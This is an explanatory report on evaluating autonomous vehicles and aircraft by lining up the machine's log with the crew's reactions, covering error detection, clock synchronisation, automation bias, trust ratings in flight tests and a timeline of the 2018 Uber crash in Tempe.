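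The coders found 414 errors from the system's perspective and 224 from the user's. Some errors belong to both categories, but others belong to only one. For example, a robot that talks over someone has departed from its design, but the person may not object, while a user may cut off a long answer that the robot is delivering exactly as designed. The coders also marked users' visible reactions to the system's errors, and users did not react to every error.

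How often people corrected the system also varied with the setting. The coders marked 85 system errors and 82 user corrections in discussions with the social robot, and 88 errors and 27 corrections in discussions with the voice assistant. The social robot's recordings came from research on handling interruptions, which may account for some of the difference. Because the ratio of corrections to errors can vary this much, evaluators can't use one crew's corrections to estimate the error rate of a different machine.

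Two coders labelled ten sessions separately, settled their differences by discussion, and then labelled the rest. Their 100 per cent agreement was the result of that discussion, so it doesn't show how often they would agree independently. The user category would also miss a user who was silently annoyed.

Cao and colleagues trained a baseline detector on facial movements, head position, tone of voice and transcribed speech, then tested it on five users who were not in its training data.

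| | Errors from the system's perspective | Errors from the user's perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors detected | 39.5% | 29.0% |
| False alarms | 163 | 97 |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy over three-second windows | 83% | 97% |

The detection rates and F1 scores imply about 34 correct detections for the system's errors and nine for the user's. Roughly one alarm in six was correct for the system's errors, and one in twelve for the user's. The 97 per cent accuracy is not evidence of good detection, because only 3.3 per cent of windows contained an error from the user's perspective, and a program that never raised an alarm would be about as accurate. Two teams beat this baseline, though Cao and colleagues don't give their scores.

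The 2026 challenge dropped conversation and used webcam video of people watching other people and robots. For one track, 45 participants watched 46 clips, 40 of which showed a failure, and the software had to predict from a viewer's face whether the clip contained one. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, report a macro F1 of 0.502 for their baseline, a neural network trained on the video. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of clip, which were 0.892 for clips with a failure and 0.113 for clips without one. The network mostly answered "failure", which was right 87 per cent of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 0.504, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

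The task may be partly impossible, because a detector cannot find a reaction that does not show on the face. Each label came from the clip, so a person who kept a blank face while watching a robot drop something still counted as an example of a reaction to failure.

In the other main track, 29 participants watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The task was to infer each prediction from about two seconds of video of the person's face. The baseline model's ROC-AUC was 0.564, only a little better than guessing. Even a perfect model would only have recovered what people expected to happen, so evaluators would still need to know how often those expectations were correct. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one track, but Parreira and colleagues don't say by how much.

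Better sensors and personal calibration may help. *Why the face?* (2025) tests a neck-worn camera that films the face from below the chin. The paper reports that a detector using these recordings outperformed standard methods based on ordinary video and generalised particularly well to new data from people it had already learned from. A test team works with the same few crew members for months, so it could collect examples from each of them. The team would still have to find out whether a trained pilot in a helmet and oxygen mask shows enough of a reaction to detect.

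A visible reaction can lag behind the error that causes it. *REPAIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting failed robot replies, treats the end of the reply as the earliest point at which a reaction can reasonably be expected, because the listener can't know that an answer is wrong before hearing it. Similarly, if a car travelling at 15 metres per second fails to detect a pedestrian 60 metres away, the safety driver may not notice anything wrong until two seconds later, when the car is 30 metres away and still hasn't slowed down. An evaluator who checks only the moment of the fault would then miss the driver's reaction.

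### Silent failures

Researchers call a failure silent when the system misses a hazard and gives no alarm or request to take over. The crew may still see the hazard themselves, but if it is hidden, they have nothing to react to until it appears.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a driving simulator. Three of the hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, though the parked car was a clue. The drivers watched recordings of drives that the researchers had prepared, and a takeover meant turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake beyond a tenth of its travel.

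The published counts cover 218 of the 288 events. Drivers took over in 186 and failed to in 32, or about 15 per cent. After adjusting for the other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of a takeover were about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and about fifteen times lower at night than by day. These multiples are imprecise (the first could be from about 3 to 25), but the direction is clear. Drivers also reacted about a second earlier when the hazard was visible.

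A real crew might do worse, because these drivers had practised on a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single session, whereas a safety driver may go months without one. But nobody in a simulator is in danger, which might make people slower to act than they would be on a road.

Displays can make a silent failure visible. Wang and colleagues gave some drivers a view with boxes around every object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Others saw the car's planned path, both displays, or neither. Drivers with the boxes alone reported better situation awareness than those with no display, and drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over. But the displays had no significant direct effect on takeovers, and drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the hazard.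 Drivers who could see the planned path reported more trust in the car than those with no display, even though the car failed in every event they rated.

### How far to revise a judgement

The arithmetic for the mine detector also applies to the crew's reactions. Suppose one in a hundred stretches of driving contains a fault, and the crew react to 5 per cent of the stretches without one. Both figures are invented for illustration, but the detection rates in the first two rows below come from the simulator study and the 2025 baseline for system errors.

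| Evidence | Share of faults that prompt a reaction | Chance of a fault after a reaction | Chance of a fault after no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 85% | 15% | 0.16% |
| Automatic detection from faces and voices | 40% | 7% | 0.64% |
| Any reaction to a fault with no outward sign | 5% | 1% | 1% |

A takeover raises the estimated chance of a fault about fifteenfold, though most takeovers would still be false alarms. When an attentive crew leave the controls alone, the estimated chance of a fault they could have noticed falls to about a sixth of its earlier value. A calm face and voice, as judged by the 2025 detector, would reduce that chance by only about a third.

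The last row describes the car that stops at any patch of the right shade of red. On an ordinary course, its passengers would react no more often than if it were reading the signs properly, so their calm isn't evidence that it is, however far it drives.

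## Combining the two records

To compare a crew's reactions with the machine's log, evaluators need to match entries that describe the same moment. This takes some work because the recorders usually run on separate clocks. In a flight trial, for example, the autonomy computer might timestamp the log, while a cockpit camera timestamps the video and a wristband timestamps the pilot's heart rate.

### Putting both records on one clock

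Clocks on separate devices drift apart. Goodwin (2026), in *The Metrology Atlas*, measured timing errors in the recordings of 6,388 surgical patients, whose monitors each had their own clock. One device's clock drifted by 63 parts per million relative to the computer that collected the data, and another's drifted by 104 in the opposite direction. Without correction, two such clocks would be about 0.6 seconds apart after an hour. The devices also reset their clocks periodically, so the error grew steadily and then jumped back. The median timing error between the brain and heart recordings was 794 milliseconds before correction and 42 afterwards.

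Starting every recorder at the same moment doesn't prevent drift, so the computers need to keep comparing clocks during the trial. Kothe, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *The lab streaming layer for synchronized multimodal recording*, describe free software that does this over a local network, using a method modelled on the one that keeps internet computers on time. Computer A sends a message at time t₀ on its own clock. Computer B receives it at t₁ and replies at t₂ on B's clock, and A receives the reply at t₃. If the message takes equally long in both directions, B's clock is ahead of A's by

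offset = ((t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₃)) / 2

Suppose A sends the message at 10.000 seconds, B receives it at 10.530 and replies at 10.531, and A receives the reply at 10.061. The offset is (0.530 + 0.470) / 2, or 0.5 seconds, which evaluators should subtract from B's timestamps.

This method can't correct delays before the data reach a computer. A camera may hold a frame before passing it on, and the software then stamps the frame with its arrival time. Kothe and colleagues advise measuring this delay at least once for every device. For the *Everyday Activity Science and Engineering Table Setting Dataset*, researchers used the same software and found that timestamps varied by only about a millisecond. But when they checked the video streams with a loud clap, they could confirm only that the streams agreed to within 0.4 seconds.

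Events that several sensors pick up can also align recordings after the trial. When a car hits a bump, the accelerometer, microphone and cameras all register it, and a turn of the steering wheel affects both the telemetry and the video. In *Automated Synchronization of Driving Data Using Vibration and Steering Events*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2015) shifted the recordings in time until these patterns matched best. Their average error was 13 milliseconds, and longer recordings gave smaller errors.

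Some research teams accept much larger errors. For *PhysDrive* (2025), a set of recordings of drivers in cars, researchers checked the timestamps by hand before each session and guaranteed only that drift stayed within a second. For *UL-DD* (2025), a dataset on drowsy driving, researchers aligned the simulator's telemetry by watching the video to see when it began. A one-second error hardly matters for drowsiness, which develops over minutes, but it matters a lot when evaluators want to know who noticed a problem first.

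Suppose the machine raises an alarm 40.0 seconds into a flight, and the pilot's hand starts moving towards the disengage switch at 40.3. If the cockpit camera's clock is half a second slow, the video will timestamp the movement at 39.8. An evaluator would conclude that the pilot noticed the problem before the alarm, even though the alarm may have prompted the movement. If the clock is half a second fast, a movement that began at 39.7, before the alarm, will be timestamped at 40.2 and appear to have followed it.

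When the gap between two events is smaller than the possible timing error, evaluators should leave the order undecided. In Wang and Zhou's takeover data, the median gap between the driver's first input and disengagement was 0.08 seconds, so clocks half a second apart would make the recorded order unreliable.

Evaluators also shouldn't align the clocks using the event they want to study. If they match a pilot's flinch to the machine's alarm, the two will appear simultaneous even if they weren't. Goodwin avoids this by checking each clock correction against a signal that wasn't used to calculate it. With three or more clocks, evaluators can also check that the differences in rate from A to B, B to C and C back to A add up to zero.

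### Measurements at different rates

In one second, a system might produce thirty video frames and ten lists of detected objects, while a heart monitor gives one number. A questionnaire may give one number for the whole flight. Software can repeat or interpolate the slower measurements to fill every row of a table, but this adds no information. At ten rows a second, an hour of recording takes up 36,000 rows, and an evaluator who copies one trust rating into all of them still has only one rating.

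A slow measurement usually covers a period of time, which may have ended before the timestamp. In Goodwin's surgical data, each heart-rate value covered six seconds of heartbeats, ending about 1 to 2.3 seconds before the timestamp. A value stamped at 50 seconds therefore covered roughly the period from 42 to 48 seconds, so a high value at 50 could not be a response to an alarm that sounded at 49.

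It is safer to keep the original measurements, note the period each one covers, and compare the two records over segments several seconds long. Goodwin also labels derived results with the earliest time anyone could have known them. In a trial, this label would stop evaluators from explaining a pilot's decision with information that became available only later.

### Allowing for the crew's reaction time

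The delay before a reaction appears depends on the measure. Skin conductance usually starts to rise one to four seconds after an event and peaks after three to six, according to *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, the average delay was about two seconds for one video and four for another.

Visible reactions can take much longer. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people who used it. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, on average 18.8 seconds after the error first became recognisable. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. Some users were looking at their phones or had walked away. Safety drivers sometimes do this too, although they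 shouldn't.

Testers can change the delay by asking questions. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), 28 people worked with a robot arm. For half of them, the robot watched for facial and spoken reactions and, when it detected one, asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" These people took 9.8 seconds on average to report an assembly error aloud, compared with 11.2 seconds for people whose robot never asked. A test engineer who keeps checking on a pilot over the radio may also get faster reports than the pilot would give in service.

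Evaluators have to decide how long after an event a reaction still counts. A longer window includes more late reactions but also more coincidences. If a crew member laughs, swears or shifts position at random about once a minute, the chance of at least one such action is 8 per cent in a five-second window and 39 per cent in a 30-second window. Evaluators should therefore set the window for each measure before they see how well the records match.

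They should also choose reactions that are rare when the machine works properly. The coffee robot's users smiled after 60 per cent of its errors, but they also smiled in 62 per cent of interactions when no error was under way. They grimaced after 21 per cent of errors and stepped in to help the robot after 44 per cent, and the researchers saw neither reaction at other times.

### Marking events separately

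An evaluator who knows that an alarm sounded at 40 seconds will probably look more closely at the pilot's face at that moment. One person should therefore mark the crew's reactions and another the machine's log, each without seeing the other record. Psychologists take similar precautions. In *The effect of gradual extinction training*, the experimenter who scored skin responses didn't know what kind of trial each response came from.

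In a vehicle trial, the person marking the video should not hear the alarm or see the cockpit displays. They should also watch the whole recording, or clips that include randomly chosen quiet periods, because clips cut only around the alarms would reveal when they sounded. Both people should finish their lists before anyone combines them.

### The four combinations

For each segment of the trial, the machine either warned or didn't, and the crew either reacted or didn't.

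| | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both warn | A fault that affected how the machine moved; a crew that noticed the alarm; difficult conditions that unsettled both | Find out whether the crew could see or hear the alarm, then trace the fault through the log |
| Only the machine warns | A false alarm; an error that the software corrected in time; a fault with no outward sign; a crew looking elsewhere | Check where the crew were looking, then run the segment forward in a simulator |
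| Only the crew react | Something unrelated to the machine; correct behaviour that they disliked; a fault that the alarm can't detect | Ask what they noticed before showing them the log |
| Neither warns | Nothing was wrong; a fault hidden from both | Compare a random sample with outside measurements, and plant faults to see whether anyone notices |

In difficult conditions, both records can show warnings even when the system has no fault. Heavy rain, for example, may make the software's object labels unstable and the passengers nervous while the car drives well. Evaluators can compare the segment with others recorded in similar rain to check whether both warnings usually appear in such weather.

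When the internal record shows a warning but the crew doesn't react, the software may have made a real error that never reached the controls. A car might briefly lose track of a cyclist and find them again before it needs to brake. The passengers have nothing to react to, but the same error could be dangerous if the cyclist were closer. The simulator run should therefore include versions with less time or distance to spare.

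When the crew reacts but the system raises no alarm, the reaction often concerns how people expect a machine to behave. The coffee robot sometimes took two cups on purpose, to protect users from the heat, and some users thought this was a mistake. Others who had seen it fail at a step reacted when it got that step right, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time". An evaluator who counted every reaction as an error would have counted these successes as errors too.

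Conversation can help explain a reaction. People who used the robot in groups said something informative about an error, beyond the fact that it had occurred, in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for people who used it alone. Groups also said much more that had nothing to do with the robot, but a recording of two crew members may still contain an explanation that a lone pilot would have to give afterwards.

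### A worked example

In an invented example, a trial has 1,000 segments, 20 of which contain a fault. The alarm sounds in 80 per cent of the segments with a fault and 5 per cent of those without. The crew react in 60 per cent of the segments with a fault and 10 per cent of those without. We assume for now that the alarm's errors are independent of the crew's.

Both will then warn in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the 20 faulty segments, or 9.6, and in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent of the 980 fault-free segments, or 4.9. About 66 per cent of these 14.5 segments contain a fault. The same calculation gives the other rows.

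| | Segments with a fault | Segments without a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warn | 9.6 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Only the machine warns | 6.4 | 44.1 | 13% |
| Only the crew react | 2.4 | 93.1 | 2.5% |
| Neither warns | 1.6 | 837.9 | 0.2% |

Odds make it easier to see what each warning contributes. Before any warning, the odds of a fault are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm is 16 times as likely in a faulty segment as in a sound one (0.80 / 0.05), and a crew reaction is six times as likely (0.60 / 0.10). If the errors are independent, evaluators can multiply these figures, so an alarm and a crew reaction together multiply the odds by 96, making them 96 to 49.

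The table can also help a test team decide what to review. The team would find 16 of the 20 faults by examining the about 65 segments with an alarm. Adding the about 95 segments where only the crew reacted would more than double the work and reveal only 2.4 more faults. But these may be the most useful faults for improving the alarm, because it missed them all.

### When the crew can see the alarm

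If the crew can see the alarm, they might react to half of its false alarms instead of a tenth. There are 49 false alarms (5 per cent of 980), so with everything else unchanged, both records would warn in 24.5 sound segments instead of 4.9. They would still both warn in 9.6 faulty ones. The records would therefore agree on more than twice as many warnings without detecting any more faults, and the chance of a fault when both warn would fall from 66 per cent to 9.6 / 34.1, or about 28 per cent.

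Experiments with doctors suggest that a shift of this size is realistic for some people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI findings. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

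Experience doesn't always protect people this well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Test teams should therefore measure how far their own crew follow the alarm, for example by comparing runs with the alarm visible to runs with it hidden.

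A crew that relies on the alarm may also stop looking for faults that don't trigger it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses such over-reliance. If the crew in the example noticed 30 per cent of the faults that the alarm missed, instead of 60 per cent, the number missed by both would rise from 1.6 to 2.8.

If the crew don't need the alarm for safety, the test team can record it without showing it to them, so that it doesn't influence their reactions. Otherwise, the log should include exactly when the alarm appeared in the cockpit, and evaluators should treat any later reaction as a possible response to it.

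Combining separate judgments can work better than giving people advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using an AI's judgment, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the first, a person saw the AI's answer before deciding. In the second, a person and the AI answered separately, and another person made the decision when they disagreed. The second method led to more correct decisions in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed the extra person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

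### Why separate observers can make the same mistakes

Keeping the observers apart doesn't make their errors independent. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person was right 71 per cent of the time if the AI was right, but only 47 per cent if it was wrong. The cases the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this effect mathematically for a radiologist and a computer that both look for signs of cancer. Applied to a trial, with *m* as the machine's chance of missing a particular fault and *c* as the crew's, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

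P(both miss) = average(m) × average(c) + covariance(m, c)

The covariance is positive when the machine and the crew tend to miss the same faults. Suppose half of the 20 faults are easy and half are hard. The machine misses 5 per cent of the easy ones and 35 per cent of the hard ones, and the crew miss 15 and 65 per cent. Their overall miss rates are still 20 and 40 per cent, but the covariance is 0.0375. The chance that both miss a fault therefore rises from 8 to 11.75 per cent, and the average number of faults missed by both rises from 1.6 to 2.35.

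A pedestrian in dark clothing at night might be hard for both a camera and a driver to see. A radar fault in bright sunshine might be a problem only for the machine, so the crew's record would add more then. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures. Making their computer ten times less likely to miss easy cancers reduced the overall miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on difficult cancers, a tenth of the total, reduced it from 18.9 to 17.1 per cent, because readers depended more on the computer's help with those.

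Strigini and colleagues also warn that a correlation between the two observers can have more than one cause. People may follow the machine, or both may succeed on easy cases and fail on hard ones. Evaluators can try to separate these causes by comparing cases of similar difficulty, but they may need many more runs.

Shared misses also make it harder to estimate how many faults nobody found. Software engineers have borrowed a method called capture–recapture from biologists, who use it to estimate animal populations, and El Emam and Laitenberger studied its use with two inspectors. If one inspector finds *a* defects, the other finds *b*, and *d* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

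N = a × b / d

In the example with independent errors, the machine finds 16 faults, the crew find 12, and 9.6 are on both lists. The estimate is 16 × 12 / 9.6, which is exactly 20. With easy and hard faults, the overlap rises to 10.35, and the estimate falls to about 18.6. Evaluators would think about 0.9 faults were on neither list, when the real number was 2.35.

The method also needs someone to confirm which warnings were genuine, and it can't count faults that neither observer could detect. For example, if the car stops for a shade of red that appeared only on stop signs, neither list would include that flaw.

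### Trust and trust thresholds in the Ribbit flight tests

Ribbit, a company in Toronto, has developed software that can taxi, take off, fly and land a two-seat light aeroplane, with a pilot aboard or supervising from the ground. Its tests between 2021 and 2023 produced about 200 hours of data from the moving aircraft. Wang and colleagues used these data in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* to study how the crew's trust changed during a flight.

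Two test pilots and three test engineers reviewed synchronised cockpit video, flight displays and graphs comparing the software's targets with what the aircraft did. They then estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust), and estimated their trust threshold on the same scale.

In Wang and colleagues' model, a pilot intervenes when the threshold exceeds trust, which can happen even if trust doesn't fall. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.8 while the threshold rises from 0.3 during taxi to 0.7 during takeoff. The margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so even a small surprise might lead the pilot to take over.

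The cockpit video fits this account. The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch during takeoff and landing, and rested away from the switch during taxi and cruise. The crew said that takeoff felt riskier and required more work, and that a sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off reduced their trust even when it was safe. They reported the highest thresholds during landing.

A hand near the switch during takeoff is weak evidence of a fault, because pilots put it there on normal takeoffs too. Evaluators would learn more by comparing one takeoff with others in similar wind. Even then, they couldn't tell from the hand's position whether trust fell or the threshold rose. If a pilot's threshold stayed at 0.3 while trust fell to 0.4, the margin would be 0.1, as in the example above, but the cause might reflect worse on the software.

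During taxiing, the engineers saw the software working as intended, but the pilot could still find it unsatisfactory. Ribbit had set it to accelerate and brake more gently than human pilots usually do, and the pilot sometimes preferred to taxi manually when the test was about something else. Wang and colleagues represent this impatience as a rise in the threshold, with trust roughly steady. The software needed no repair, though the team might still decide to make it taxi faster.

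Pilots sometimes objected even when they knew that the software could do the job better. To measure how the aircraft responded to its controls, the crew had to make it oscillate at increasing speeds. Pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, although it had finer control. They may have preferred to fly themselves because they felt in charge and because the motion was uncomfortable.

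These comparisons are useful, but the trust ratings are weaker evidence than the synchronised recordings make them seem. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. The participants inferred it afterwards from the data, including when the pilot had disengaged the software, how the pilot's body language had changed and how far the aircraft had strayed from its intended path. They had also carried out the tests, so they may have remembered how each one ended.

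This makes the explanation of takeovers circular. A pilot who watches a recording of himself reaching for the switch will probably report that his trust was near or below the threshold. If evaluators then attribute the takeover to trust falling below the threshold, they are relying on a rating that the takeover helped to produce. The ratings would fit the takeovers well even if trust had played no part in the decision. Similarly, ratings that participants based partly on flight-path errors aren't independent evidence that the crew noticed those errors.

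Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust afterwards from tests run for other purposes, and they plan studies designed to measure it. Their analysis covers only normal operations, so it can't show whether a crew's trust falls when the software develops a fault.

A future trial could ask pilots for short ratings during planned pauses, before they see any flight data. Evaluators could also cut each cockpit video several seconds before a takeover, mix these clips with similar ones from uneventful periods, and ask people who weren't aboard to rate the pilot's confidence. If low ratings predicted takeovers the raters hadn't seen, the ratings would provide evidence beyond the takeovers themselves. Evaluators could then compare the ratings with errors in the machine's log, which the raters also wouldn't have seen.

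## The 2018 Uber test crash, second by second

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, investigators obtained both the software's log and a video of the person supervising the car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

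The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system. It was night, and the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk.

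Uber supplied the log and a playback of the sensor data. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules separately recorded the car's motion, and the NTSB found that their data agreed with Uber's. No comparable record could confirm how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg, so that part of the account depends on Uber's own data.

### The two records side by side

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
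|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; label "vehicle", no predicted path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; label "other", predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Label "vehicle", predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Label "vehicle", predicted to travel along the lane to the car's left | Looking down |
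| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label "bicycle", predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Label "bicycle", predicted to travel along the left lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
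| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The NTSB gives only approximate times for her glances, but she seems to have looked up about 0.8 seconds before the alert, so she probably wasn't reacting to it.

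### Why the software could not predict her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use those pedestrians' measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

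Each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this as part of the software's design.

Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg walked about 9 metres across the road in the 5.6 seconds after the first detection, a brisk 1.6 metres per second. The system could have predicted her path from her earlier positions, because a line through them would have led into the car's lane.

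A stable label would not have been enough, however. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had not changed since the previous observation, and the software did use the pedestrian's recent positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there.

The errors continued when she reached the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked. The software correctly detected that a collision was imminent, but it predicted that a bicycle would travel along the car's lane, when a person was crossing it.

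### A log without a failure

The system reported no sensor or software failures during the trip. Its radar and lidar detected Herzberg, and it tracked her until the impact. Some faults, such as a data recording problem, would have made the system disengage and alert Vasquez, but repeatedly changing an object's classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown did not count as a fault.

The car slowed from 44.7 mph at 2.7 seconds before impact to 40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made at 3.6 seconds. This drop in speed could also mislead an evaluator, because it looks like a response to Herzberg.

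An alarm triggered by changing labels might have been false most of the time, even though the changes look like an obvious warning in hindsight. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB does not report how often labels changed on those drives when there was no danger.

### The second without braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the deceleration at more than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

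If the danger remained after a second, the car would brake if braking within the limits could prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

No alert sounded when suppression began because the system was designed to sound one only with the slowdown that might follow. Uber expected the operator to recognise the hazard unaided. The NTSB gives no other reason for the lack of an earlier alert, though one would have passed the software's false alarms on to the operator. Vasquez therefore had one second to take over, with no warning from the software that she needed to.

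Removing the delay alone would not have prevented this crash. Braking would have increased by 5 metres per second squared every second, so the car would have needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The extra braking would have reduced the speed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, before impact. Even that reduction would have required Uber to let the car brake for a collision it could not avoid.

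An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably also have come too late. Earlier in the trip, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to stop the car.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes might have done better, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the car's sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre tested a standard XC90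 on a track with a crash dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

### The warning in the operator video

The software's log of Herzberg covers less than six seconds, but the video showed signs of trouble much earlier. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34 per cent of that time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

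In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance lasted about five seconds, so its length was not unusual for her.

The camera recorded where Vasquez looked but not what she was looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet operators used to report events, but the tablet's data contain no interaction at that time. According to streaming service records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Sperling (2018) reports that police who watched the video thought she appeared to smirk or laugh at times while looking down.

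According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was instead reading a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. The difference affects how much blame she deserves, but she wasn't watching the road in either account.

Uber could have discovered this behaviour before the crash. It told NTSB that managers randomly checked the operator videos. It couldn't document how often, but said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used these checks to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos.

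Relying on reports became riskier in autumn 2017, when Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop and could have noticed a colleague using a phone. Uber said a new tablet made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars.

Other information about Vasquez was reassuring. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that she had driven the test loop 73 times, had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The award's criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could all be judged without measuring where she looked.

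### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The driver's seat had a clear view of Herzberg from the time the software first detected her. The car was leaving a curve at that point, and drivers in a curve tend to watch their own lane, so even a careful operator might not have noticed her at once. But it reached the straight part of the road 3.9 seconds before impact, as she was entering the lane to its left.

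NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. The limit was 3.5 seconds from the first detection. These limits seem cautious. Police measured the car's average braking on that road at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate, it could stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed.

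In the forward-facing video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (about 194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance overstates how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg that night.

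It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably have expected an operator to stay attentive. The NTSB writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they detect fewer failures when failures are rare. A commentator argues on his website, Visual Expert, that this analysis contradicts the NTSB's conclusion that Vasquez caused the crash. The objection has some merit, since even the drivers in the simulator study missed some silent failures.

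However, the NTSB's calculation is for an operator who was watching the road and doesn't depend on how many operators would have done so. The agency also describes the 26.5-second glance as deliberate distraction, which is more than the lapses in attention that affect someone trying to concentrate.

### How IDA's early explanations compare

In June 2018, before the investigation ended, Sparrow and colleagues at IDA listed four possible explanations for the car's failure to stop. They called these speculative and said that deciding between them would require the car's world model.

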